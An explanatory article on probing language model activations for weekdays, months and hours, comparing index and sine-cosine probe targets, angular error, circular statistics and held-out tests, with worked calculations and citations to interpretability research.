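# Probing language models for weekdays, months and hours: sine-cosine targets, angular error and held-out tests

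## Probes, cyclic labels and circles in activation space

A probe is a small model, usually a linear regression, that researchers train to read some quantity from a neural network's internal activations. Probes are among the most common tools of interpretability, the study of how trained networks represent and process information. The quantity can be anything with a label, such as a word's part of speech, the latitude of a city or the year of an event. Weekdays, months and hours pose a special difficulty because they are cyclic, meaning that the last value is next to the first. Sunday is one day from Monday, but numbering the days from Monday = 0 puts them six apart. How researchers encode the label, score the prediction and choose the test examples can determine whether a network appears to represent the week as a cycle.

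Probing requires access to a model's activations, so the published experiments on weekdays and months use open-weight models such as GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B rather than the frontier models of 2026.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the prompt "The meeting is on Monday" has five. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds another vector to it, based partly on the earlier tokens. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so the five-token prompt produces 130 activations, or about 300,000 numbers.

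A weekday probe reads one activation at a time, so the choice of token position matters. In the phrase "on Monday", the activation at "Monday" can draw on the word itself, but the activation at "on" can reflect at most a prediction of it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed for places and dates at the last token of each name, layer by layer, and work on weekdays and months often does the same.

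The surrounding words also affect how a model represents a month. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months without any context. "May", which is also a verb, was out of place at every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer.

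### Fitting and testing a linear probe

To fit a probe, researchers run many prompts through the model, save one activation x for each, and pair it with a label y. A linear probe predicts

ŷ = w · x + b

with one weight in w for each number in the activation and a constant b. Least squares picks the w and b that make the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − ŷ)², as small as possible. The simplicity is deliberate. A large, flexible probe could work out the answer for itself from scattered traces, whereas a linear one can only weight and add the numbers already there.

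Even a linear probe is often too flexible. Seven weekdays in twenty sentence frames make 140 examples, while a probe on Gemma 2 2B has 2,305 adjustable parameters. With more parameters than examples, least squares can generally match every training label exactly, even if the labels are randomly shuffled. A good fit to the training data is then no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, so it has to be scored on held-out examples.

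Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the year from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per word. They used the embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, with sixty years for training and the rest for testing. When the number of input dimensions reached sixty, the training error fell to zero and the test error rose sharply to a peak.

Ridge regression removed that peak. It adds a penalty on large weights, so that the fit minimises

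Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the price. The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation: split the data into parts, fit on all but one, test on the part left over, and rotate. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), which predicts human reading times from activations, uses ten parts. The choice must stay inside the training set, or the test data leak into the probe. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tries twenty values of λ between 0.01 and 1,000 in this way.

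A second remedy is to give the probe fewer inputs. Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, ranked by how much variation each accounts for, and a probe can take only the first few as inputs. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used five for the first circular probes of weekdays and months. The discarded components may contain the quantity of interest, since the largest variation may concern something else. The weekday and month circles the paper reports in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B were usually clearest in the second and third components, because the first tracked a kind of intensity.

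The standard score is R², the share of the variance in the target that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the labels. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. If the weekdays are numbered 0 to 6 and equally frequent, the labels have a variance of 4, so a mean squared error of 1 gives an R² of 0.75. A mean squared error of 6 gives an R² of −0.5, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

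A positive R² on held-out data needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a regression that uses only counts of short sequences in the names, without a network. The score also depends on which data the researchers hold out. For places in New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.219. When they held out whole boroughs, their probes did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that neighbouring places in the training set contributed a good deal to the ordinary score. The problem is worse for weekdays, because a test set of new sentences usually contains the same seven days as the training set.

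### Two ways to write a cyclic label

An index probe is a linear probe that predicts the index k of a weekday, month or hour. The index runs from 0 to n − 1, where n is the period (7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 24 for hours). Alternatively, the values can be spaced evenly around a circle, at the angles 2πk/n, and the probe can predict the two coordinates of each point, cos(2πk/n) and sin(2πk/n).

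| Day | Index k | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Sunday is the farthest day from Monday in the index column, but in the last two columns it is as close to Monday as Tuesday is.

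A sine-cosine probe has two outputs, each with its own weights and constant:

ĉ = w₁ · x + b₁ and ŝ = w₂ · x + b₂

Researchers convert the probe's cosine and sine outputs, ĉ and ŝ, back into a day using the two-argument arctangent, atan2(ŝ, ĉ), which returns the angle of the point (ĉ, ŝ). Multiplying that angle, in radians, by n/2π gives a position on the index scale, wrapped round where necessary. The ordinary arctangent of ŝ/ĉ gives the same angle for opposite points on the circle, because they have the same ratio. For example, if ĉ = −0.5 and ŝ = 0.2, atan2 gives 158.2°, which is close to Thursday, but the ordinary arctangent gives −21.8°, which is closest to Monday.

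This is still a linear probe. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and because the squared errors of the two outputs are added together, the fit amounts to two separate linear regressions. The only nonlinear step is atan2, which is applied after the fit and has no adjustable parameters.

The geometry explains why it works. Suppose the activations for the seven days lie on a circle of radius r around a centre m, in a plane with perpendicular unit directions u and v:

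x = m + r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v

If the weekday activations x lie on a circle with centre m and radius r, in a plane spanned by perpendicular unit vectors u and v, then u · (x − m)/r equals cos θ and v · (x − m)/r equals sin θ, where θ is the day's angle on the circle. Both are linear in x, however the plane sits within the 2,304 dimensions. A linear readout cannot match the day's index in the same way, because it rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other, while the index climbs steadily from Monday to Sunday and then drops back.

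### Why calendar words form circles

It is not obvious that a network trained to predict text should arrange months in a ring. Work from 2026 traces the arrangement to a regularity in the text itself. Karkada and colleagues start from how often two words i and j occur near each other, P_ij, compared with how often they would by chance, P_iP_j. Their normalised measure is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

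which is positive for words that keep company more than chance predicts. In English Wikipedia its value for two months depends, to a good approximation, only on the number of months between them. January and February behave like June and July, and also like December and January.

The rest is mathematics. Write the values for the twelve months as a 12 × 12 table, and each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table (the patterns that it merely rescales) are always waves round the cycle. They come in cosine and sine pairs of equal strength, because the gap from January to March is the same as the gap from March to January. Word-embedding methods in the style of word2vec approximately store the strongest of these patterns, as Karkada and other co-authors had shown in 2025. Month number m therefore receives coordinates proportional to

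√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the waves. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave is the strongest, and the first two principal components trace a circle. Up to scale and rotation, those two coordinates are the targets of a sine-cosine probe. The next pair runs round twice a year and bends the ring into a saddle.

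*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reaches the same result using group theory and checks it on a much smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million tokens. The average co-occurrence at each distance between months predicts the values for individual month pairs with an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. In the main plane of the embeddings, the median step from one month to the next is 31° (ideally 30°), and in the double-frequency plane it is 66° (ideally 60°).

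The circle does not depend on months appearing together in text. Karkada and colleagues replaced every month-to-month co-occurrence entry with the value expected by chance, and the embeddings still formed a ring with the months in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August", and those associations are enough to recover the calendar. In one test, ten strongly seasonal words sufficed, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

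The proofs cover only word embeddings. For language models the support is empirical, and the month activations of Gemma 2 2B match the predicted shape well. These measurements also concern months, and there is less statistical evidence for weekdays. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) is the main source of that evidence. The researchers trained autoencoders, which are networks that pass their input through a narrow layer and rebuild it, on records of which common words occur in a stretch of text. The months formed a circle in both the raw WikiText data and the trained weights, and the days of the week formed one in a replication on OpenWebText, a web corpus.

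In the same experiments, the months moved towards mutually perpendicular directions as the narrow layer grew wider, and the circle disappeared.

### Four claims a probe result may support

When a sine-cosine probe scores well on weekdays, a researcher might draw any of four conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the weekday can be decoded from the activation, that the seven days lie in order on a circle, that positions between two days mean something, or that the model uses the circle to produce its answers.

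A label counts as decodable if a probe scores above a sensible baseline on held-out data. This is easy to achieve for a weekday read at its own token, since any set of activations that keeps the seven names distinct is enough. A failure is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish "presence-coding", in which a network marks each value separately with no particular relation between them, from "value-coding", in which a real-valued quantity such as a sine or cosine is linearly readable. If a network represents the seven days in seven unrelated directions, they can be decoded perfectly even though they have no cyclic order. But a linear map can send seven independent vectors to any seven points, so a sine-cosine probe fitted on all seven days will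 still place them on a circle, and testing it on new sentences about the same days may not reveal the mistake. Better evidence is a ring in the principal components, which are computed without the labels, or a correct prediction for a day absent from training.

Any curve through seven points includes positions between them, whether or not those positions represent anything in the model. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) sets two requirements for treating such a curve as continuous. Ordinary inputs must produce activations that fall in the gaps, and the model's outputs must respond to intermediate positions as they should to intermediate values.

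Probing alone gives correlational evidence, whereas the claim that a model uses the information a probe finds is causal. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that early work largely assumed such use. Researchers can test it by intervening, for example with an ablation, in which they remove or overwrite part of an activation and see whether the model's answers change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with making the distinction between probing and use explicit in 2021, when they removed the information that a probe had identified and found that a property's probe score need not track its importance to the model's task.

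Probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. Swapping activations at some middle-layer positions changes the prediction, even though a probe recovers little of the count there. At some final-layer positions, a probe decodes the count accurately, but swapping the activations no longer affects the answer.

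A model may or may not use the circles in its activation space to compute. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113. The data had no co-occurrence pattern to copy, but the network's embeddings still contained circles. Removing the sine and cosine directions cut accuracy from 100% to about 3%, while keeping only those directions left it at 94%, which shows that the network computes with its circles. A model may not use a circle of months inherited from word statistics in this way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) find such a circle in Llama-3.1-8B, but also find that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary base-10 addition.

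## Predicting the day number from a perfect circle of weekdays

An index probe is a natural first choice for weekdays because linear probes trained on plain numbers had already worked for places, dates and quantities. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear ridge probes on tens of thousands of names to predict either latitude and longitude or a date. On Llama-2-70b, the largest model they tested, the held-out R² was 0.911 for places around the world, 0.835 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes performed only slightly better than the linear ones.

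In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) applied the method to addition problems. The numbers had between two and ten digits, so the probes predicted their base-2 logarithms. R² was high at every layer of the LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B models, and nonlinear probes again had no clear advantage. Pushing Mistral 7B's activations along the probe's direction made the model give a larger answer in up to 73% of trials. However, fewer than half of the probes' predictions came within 1% of the true number. R² can be high despite such errors when the labels cover a wide range. Here, a typical error of half a unit on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to predicting 1,414 instead of 1,000, would still leave R² above 0.99.

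Dates and quantities do not wrap around. Longitude does, but its jump from 180° to −180° causes little trouble because it falls in the middle of the Pacific, where few people live. But the usual numbering of the week jumps between Sunday and Monday, and a weekday data set normally contains many examples of both.

### Seven points on a unit circle

Suppose a model represents the seven weekdays as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with no noise and no other dimensions. The formulas and figures below are original calculations unless a source is named.

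Day k sits at the angle θ = 2πk/n, where n = 7. An index probe on its two coordinates predicts

ŷ = b + p cos θ + q sin θ

Across evenly spaced points, the cosines and the sines each add up to zero, they are uncorrelated with each other, and the squares of each add up to n/2. Least squares therefore gives each coefficient separately:

b = (n − 1)/2, p = (2/n) Σ k cos(2πk/n), q = (2/n) Σ k sin(2πk/n)

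The two sums have simple values. For the complex number z = cos(2π/n) + i sin(2π/n), the sum of k·zᵏ from k = 0 to n − 1 is n/(z − 1). Its real part is −n/2 and its imaginary part is −(n/2) cot(π/n). So p = −1 and q = −cot(π/n), and the two terms combine into a single wave:

ŷ = (n − 1)/2 − sin(2πk/n + π/n) / sin(π/n)

For weekdays this is 3 − cos θ − 2.077 sin θ, which gives the following predictions.

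| Day | Index | Prediction | Error | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 | +2.00 | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Tuesday |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 | −0.80 | Tuesday |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | Thursday |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 | +0.80 | Saturday |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 | +0.25 | Saturday |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 | −2.00 | Friday |

The best possible index probe on a perfect circle predicts Wednesday for Monday and Friday for Sunday, and gets only three of the seven days right. Measuring its errors the short way round the circle, as angular error does, would not improve the result, since Monday would still be two days off.

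The errors arise because Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle, so a linear probe has to give them similar outputs, but their labels are six apart. The formula puts the first value of a cycle at (n − 3)/2 and the last at (n + 1)/2, which are two steps apart however long the cycle is. For months, with January = 0, the probe predicts 4.5 for January, halfway between May and June. For hours, it predicts 10:30 in the morning for midnight.

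The share of variance explained follows from the same formula. The predicted wave has amplitude 1/sin(π/n), and so a variance of 1/(2 sin²(π/n)). The labels 0 to n − 1 have a variance of (n² − 1)/12. Dividing one by the other gives

R² = 6 / ((n² − 1) sin²(π/n))

R² is 0.664 for weekdays, 0.626 for months and 0.612 for hours, and it approaches 6/π², or 0.608, as the cycle gets longer. For weekdays, the squared errors in the table add up to 9.41 and the squared deviations of the labels from their mean add up to 28, so R² is 1 − 9.41/28 = 0.664. A sine-cosine probe on the same seven points has an R² of exactly 1 because its targets are the points' coordinates.

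Noise lowers both scores in the same proportion. If each coordinate varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sine-cosine probe falls to 0.85 and the index probe to 0.56. On its own, an index score of 0.56 cannot distinguish a circle from a noisy linear representation. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the dates of news headlines, which do not wrap round, reached 0.564 on Llama-2-7b.

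The index probe's score does not favour the correct order of the days. If a researcher numbered them Monday 0, Tuesday 2, Wednesday 4, Thursday 6, Friday 5, Saturday 3 and Sunday 1, the probe would score 0.989 on the noiseless circle. These numbers rise along one side of the circle and fall along the other, which is the only pattern a linear readout of a circle can follow.

### Moving the first day of the week

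The choice of Monday as day 0 is arbitrary. Starting the numbering at Thursday changes the weights p and q but leaves R² at 0.664, because an evenly spaced circle looks the same from every day. But the probe now places Thursday two days late and Wednesday two days early, while Monday's error shrinks from 2.00 to 0.80.

This makes the residuals, the differences between labels and predictions, more informative than the score. A researcher can fit the same activations several times, changing which day comes first. If the largest errors move with the seam, the labels are causing them. If they stay with one value, the cause probably lies in the activations, as with the word "May" out of context. Averaging each day's error over all seven numberings cancels the seam's contribution and leaves only the error specific to that day. If the days instead lay evenly spaced along a straight line from Monday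 to Sunday, the score (R²) would be 1 with Monday as day 0, but only 0.25 with Thursday or Friday as day 0 and 0.06 with any other start.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They trained a probe made of adjustable sine waves to identify weekdays and months, and all its errors fell on the first item in the list, Monday or January. When they reversed the list, the errors moved to Sunday and December. They suspect that their parametrisation gives the probe a blind spot at the value zero. The index probe has a slightly different fault, which would affect both Sunday and Monday in either order, because the reversed list still breaks between them. But in both cases the error depends on the numbering, so it is poor evidence about how the model represents Monday.

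A language model can also have trouble where a cycle starts over. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes two months after December. For intervals of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Most of its mistakes were on questions whose answers wrapped around to the start of the cycle. The model makes these mistakes without any probe, so renumbering a probe's labels would not move them.

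### Seven independent directions fit any numbering

The index probe fails on the circle because the circle lies in two dimensions, which gives the probe only two weights and a constant to match seven labels. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so the seven day averages (the mean activation for each day over many sentences) can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, an index probe can match any seven labels exactly.

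The simplest example is seven perpendicular unit vectors, e₀ to e₆, one for each day. To give day k the label y_k, set the weights to

w = y₀e₀ + y₁e₁ + … + y₆e₆

The dot product of w and e_k is y_k. Weights that fit every label exactly also exist for any seven linearly independent averages. If the averages are the rows of a matrix X and the labels form a vector y, then w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives Xw = y. The inverse exists because the rows are linearly independent.

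A linear regression on seven perpendicular unit vectors, one for each day, can fit labels in calendar order or alphabetical order (Friday = 0 to Wednesday = 6) equally well. A sine-cosine probe can too, since each of its outputs is a linear regression of this kind. It will place the days on a perfect circle in whichever order the labels give. The vectors themselves are all the same distance apart, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Friday.

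The following table gives the R² of probes fitted to all seven day averages, without noise, for three arrangements. The R² for the sine-cosine probe is the average over its two outputs.

| Arrangement of the days | Index, Monday = 0 | Index, Thursday = 0 | Index, alphabetical | Sine-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly along a straight line | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Evenly round a circle | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
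| Seven independent directions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect score from an index probe or a sine-cosine probe is therefore not evidence that the weekdays lie on a line or a circle, respectively. The score of 0.53 for alphabetical order on the circle is partly luck, because Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all come late in the alphabet in English, which puts high labels next to one another. The average score over all possible numberings is one third.

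Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same objection to their own maps. A model might have a separate, nearly perpendicular direction for each country without representing where the countries are. A latitude probe could then multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. The probe would put every city at the centre of its country, and the geography would come entirely from the labels.

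Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes with whole countries missing from the training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-7b, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the place's country was missing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark treat as weak evidence that the model itself represents location. The equivalent test for weekdays is to train the probe without one day and then test it on that day.

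Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe could score by memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 random labels, kept that label fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26 points, the probe's selectivity. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) draws from Belinkov's survey the general lesson that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only in comparison with a stated control.

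For weekdays, the control would be to shuffle the seven labels once and refit the probe. If the day averages are independent, the shuffled labels fit as well as the real ones, so the selectivity is zero.

Cyclic labels avoid this problem when many words share each position on the circle, but each weekday has a position to itself. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained circular probes on the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, using the last digit as the position. Test accuracy was 84% for a model trained to add nine-digit numbers and 11% for one trained on three-digit numbers, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Because a hundred numbers share each last digit, a probe that had only memorised its training examples would have little basis for predicting the last digits of the test numbers.

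A probe with fewer inputs can still fit randomly shuffled labels well. If a probe takes five principal components, as Engels and colleagues chose, it has at most six adjustable parameters for each output. Fitted to the averages of twelve months, it will explain on average 5/11, or 45%, of the variance of shuffled labels. For seven weekdays the figure is 5/6, or 83%, for both index and sine-cosine targets. A weekday probe on five components therefore needs to score well above 0.83 on the averages before the score is evidence of any order.

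### Real months lie between a flat circle and independent directions

Representations of months contain a yearly circle and the higher-frequency waves that the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts. In the word embeddings of Storan and colleagues, the first four principal components closely match the yearly and twice-yearly waves. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions is 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels.

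An index probe can use those extra waves. On evenly spaced points, each pair that runs h times round the cycle adds

6 / ((n² − 1) sin²(πh/n))

to R². For months, the yearly circle contributes 0.626 and the twice-yearly pair 0.168, for a total of 0.794. Adding the pairs for three, four and five cycles a year brings it to 0.979. The last 0.021 comes from a single pattern that alternates between one month and the next. Each added pair also moves the reading for January one month closer to the correct value of 0: from 4.5 with the circle alone to 3.5 with two pairs and 2.5 with three.

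Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that, for evenly spaced positions on a cycle, the best linear probe reproduces the position as a truncated Fourier series, a sum of waves that includes only the frequencies available to the probe. The unexplained share of the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components.

An index probe on months can score from about 0.63 to 1 even if the months are in perfect cyclic order. The higher-frequency waves are usually weaker, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and a ridge penalty or noise in the activations will suppress them first. The same activations could therefore give quite different scores under different penalties. The index probe also scores better the further the months depart from a plain circle, so a rising score from one layer to the next is hard to interpret.

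### A short arc looks like a line

An index probe can also score well on a perfect flat circle if the data cover only part of it. Suppose a model places the 24 hours evenly on a circle, and a researcher collects sentences about office hours, from 9:00 to 17:00. Those nine points span 120°. Measured from the middle of the arc, at 13:00, the best index probe predicts

13 + 4.37 sin(15° × (hour − 13))

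The sine of a small angle is nearly proportional to the angle, so the arc is almost straight. R² is 0.996, and the largest error is 13 minutes, at 9:00 and 17:00. New sentences about the same nine hours would give the same result. R² is still 0.981 from 7:00 to 19:00, half the clock, so a wider range does not quickly reveal the problem either.

The probe trained on office hours fails badly outside that range. It cannot output any time before 8:38 or after 17:22. It predicts 16:05 for both 16:00 and 22:00, because the two hours have the same position along the direction it measures. For 1:00, it predicts 13:00.

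The same thing can happen with weekdays. Business text may contain few weekends, and on a perfect circle the index probe's R² rises from 0.664 for all seven days to 0.956 when it is fitted only to Monday through Friday. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the days lie on a line from Monday to Friday. Testing the same probe on the weekend would reveal the mistake, because it predicts a value a little before Thursday for Saturday and a little after Tuesday for Sunday.

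## Scoring predictions on a circle

Suppose a probe predicts Monday for every Sunday and gets the other six days right, on a test set where all seven days are equally common. Its accuracy is 86%. On the index scale, with Monday = 0, its R² is −0.29, which is worse than always predicting Thursday. Its mean index error is 0.86 days, but its mean angular error, which treats Sunday and Monday as neighbours, is 0.14 days, or 7.3°.

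The table gives the same four scores for other sets of predictions. The worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

| Predictions | Accuracy | Index R² | Mean index error (days) | Mean angular error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday read as Monday, the rest right | 86% | −0.29 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Sunday read as Thursday, the rest right | 86% | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
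| Every day read as the next day | 0% | −0.50 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| The week read backwards from Monday | 14% | −1.50 | 2.57 | 1.71 |
| Always Thursday | 14% | 0.00 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

Accuracy is the same whether the probe mistakes Sunday for Monday or for Thursday. Angular error correctly penalizes the Thursday mistake more, whereas index R² penalizes the Monday mistake more, because Sunday is six steps from Monday on the index scale and only three from Thursday.

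### Angular error

For whole steps, such as days or months, let d be the difference between the predicted and true index, ignoring its sign. The angular error is

min(d, n − d)

where n is the period. For Sunday and Monday, d is 6 and n − d is 1, so the error is one day. For angles in degrees, the equivalent is the wrapped difference between the predicted angle φ and the true angle θ:

δ = ((φ − θ + 180°) mod 360°) − 180°

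The wrapped difference between the predicted and true angles lies between −180° and 180°. Its size is the angular error, and its sign shows whether the prediction is later or earlier than the true value.

A sine-cosine probe outputs an angle that may fall between two days, so a researcher can measure the error before or after rounding to the nearest day. If every prediction is 20° late, the mean angular error is 20° before rounding and zero after, because neighbouring days are 51.4° apart. The unrounded error contains more information, and rounding makes sense mainly when the question is which day the probe identifies.

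Neuroscientists routinely score angles this way when they decode head-direction cells, neurons that fire when an animal faces a particular direction. In *A Comparison of Neural Decoding Methods and Population Coding*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared twelve ways of decoding a rat's heading from recordings in five brain regions. They converted each heading to a cosine and a sine, decoded those, and converted the result back to an angle, as a sine-cosine probe does. The most accurate method, a recurrent neural network, had an average error of 34°, but ten of the twelve methods, including linear regression, did not differ significantly from one another. *An uncertainty principle for neural coding* uses a decoder even more similar to the probe in its simulations. Two model neurons each take a weighted sum of firing rates, one for the sine of the head angle and one for the cosine.

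Xu and colleagues reported the median angular error in each recording because a few very large errors can dominate the mean. But the median can hide a large error on one weekday. It is zero for a probe that predicts Thursday for every Sunday and gets the other six days right. With only seven or twelve values, the mean error for each one is also easy to list.

### Chance levels

A probe that guesses uniformly at random among the n positions on the circle has a mean angular error of n/4 steps if n is even and (n² − 1)/(4n) if n is odd. That is 1.71 days for weekdays (88°), 3 months for months and 6 hours for hours (both 90°).

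If the labels are balanced, all guesses that ignore the activation have the same mean angular error. For weekdays it is 1.71 days, whether the guess is always Monday or always Thursday. On the index scale, always guessing Thursday still gives a mean error of 1.71 days, but always guessing Monday gives 3.

When labels are unbalanced, a constant guess can do much better than uniform guessing, which still has a mean error of 6 hours for any set of clock times. If the data contain only the hours from 9:00 to 17:00 in equal numbers, answering "13:00" every time has a mean error of 2.22 hours. A probe with a mean error of 2 hours is therefore much better than uniform guessing but barely better than this constant. Likewise, if a text mentions only Monday to Friday, each equally often, "always Wednesday" is off by 1.2 days on average. A fair baseline is the single answer with the smallest mean angular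 error on the training labels.

Chance levels also make it easier to recognise a failed fit. In *Single Image Estimation of Cell Migration Direction by Deep Circular Regression*, Bruns, Lamparter and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to predict which way a cell would move from a single picture of it. Networks that output the angle itself had a mean error of about 98° on one data set and 87° on the other, roughly what guessing would achieve. Training them on the wrapped error instead of the ordinary difference did not noticeably change the results, much as it does not fix an index probe on a circle of weekdays. Networks that output the two coordinates of a point on the circle had mean errors of 31° to 34° on the first data set and 22° to 23° on the second.

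### Averaging angles

Researchers often average a probe's predictions for the same value over many sentences. Ordinary averaging fails at the seam: the average of 23:00 and 1:00 would be 12:00, or noon. The circular mean avoids this by averaging the points on the circle:

C̄ = (1/N) Σ cos θᵢ, S̄ = (1/N) Σ sin θᵢ, circular mean = atan2(S̄, C̄)

On a 24-hour circle, 23:00 and 1:00 are at 345° and 15°. Their sines cancel and their cosines average 0.966, so their circular mean is 0°, or midnight. *CircStat* (Berens) describes a MATLAB toolbox that provides the circular mean and other methods for directional data.

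The averaged point also has a length, the mean resultant length:

R̄ = √(C̄² + S̄²)

The mean resultant length, R̄, is 1 if all the angles are identical and falls as they spread out. Despite the notation, it is not related to R². *Compositional Periodic Spline Approximation for Circular Density Data in Bayes Spaces* (2026) calls √(2(1 − R̄)) the mean angular deviation. For tightly clustered angles, this is a good approximation to their typical deviation in radians. For 23:00 and 1:00, R̄ is 0.966 and the deviation is about 15°, or one hour, which is how far each time is from midnight.

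If the points cancel completely, as 0:00 and 12:00 do, R̄ is zero and there is no circular mean. *A new foreperiod effect on single-trial phase coherence. Part I* (2016), a study of brain waves, explains that the zero vector has no angle. A balanced set of weekdays therefore has no mean day, so the R² baseline of always predicting the mean corresponds to the centre of the circle rather than to a day.

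Averaging a probe's signed errors can separate a constant shift from scatter. If the probe predicts the next day every time, the errors have a circular mean of 51.4° and an R̄ of 1, so rotating all the predictions back by one day would correct them. If it predicts Thursday for Sunday and gets the other days right, R̄ is 0.73 and no rotation would help much. Neither number is enough by itself, because errors of +60° and −60° have a circular mean of zero, and R̄ is zero both when errors are spread evenly around the circle and when half the predictions are right and the other half are exactly opposite.

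Averaging the raw outputs ĉ and ŝ gives more weight to predictions with a large radius, whereas converting each prediction to an angle first gives them equal weight. Bruns and colleagues used a third method, which cuts the circle at the widest gap between predictions and then takes an ordinary mean. For 0°, 0° and 90°, this gives 30°, while the circular mean is 26.6°. The ordinary mean after cutting and the circular mean agree closely when the predictions are close together.

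### Circular correlation

A correlation coefficient is useful when the angles have no fixed starting point. Principal components can reveal a ring of weekdays without using the labels, but they do not determine where Monday falls or which direction the week runs. Angular error would penalise both arbitrary choices.

Chakraborty and Wong (2018), in *On the circular correlation coefficients for bivariate von Mises distributions*, study two coefficients that range from −1 to 1. The Jammalamadaka-Sarma coefficient measures each angle from its circular mean, which does not exist for balanced weekdays. The Fisher-Lee coefficient compares pairs of examples instead, so it does not need a mean:

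ρ = Σ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) sin(φᵢ − φⱼ) / √[Σ sin²(θᵢ − θⱼ) · Σ sin²(φᵢ − φⱼ)]

The sums run over all pairs of examples i and j, with true angles θ and predicted angles φ. The coefficient is high if pairs of days are about as far apart in the predictions as they are on the calendar, and in the same direction.

The circular correlation coefficient is 0.92 for a probe whose only error is reading Sunday as Monday, and 0.46 for one whose only error is reading Sunday as Thursday. It is exactly 1 for a probe that reads every day as the next, and exactly −1 for one that reads the week backwards, even though the backwards week has the same angular error as random guessing. A coefficient near 1 or −1 therefore shows that the order is right up to rotation and reflection, but not that the probe names the right day. The coefficient is undefined for a probe that always answers Thursday, because its predictions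 do not vary.

Chakraborty and Wong note that the coefficient ρ is zero for independent angles but can also be zero for dependent ones. This can happen with the twice-yearly wave in month representations. If the predicted angle goes round the circle twice while the months go round once, ρ is zero even though the month completely determines the prediction.

### Likelihood under a von Mises distribution

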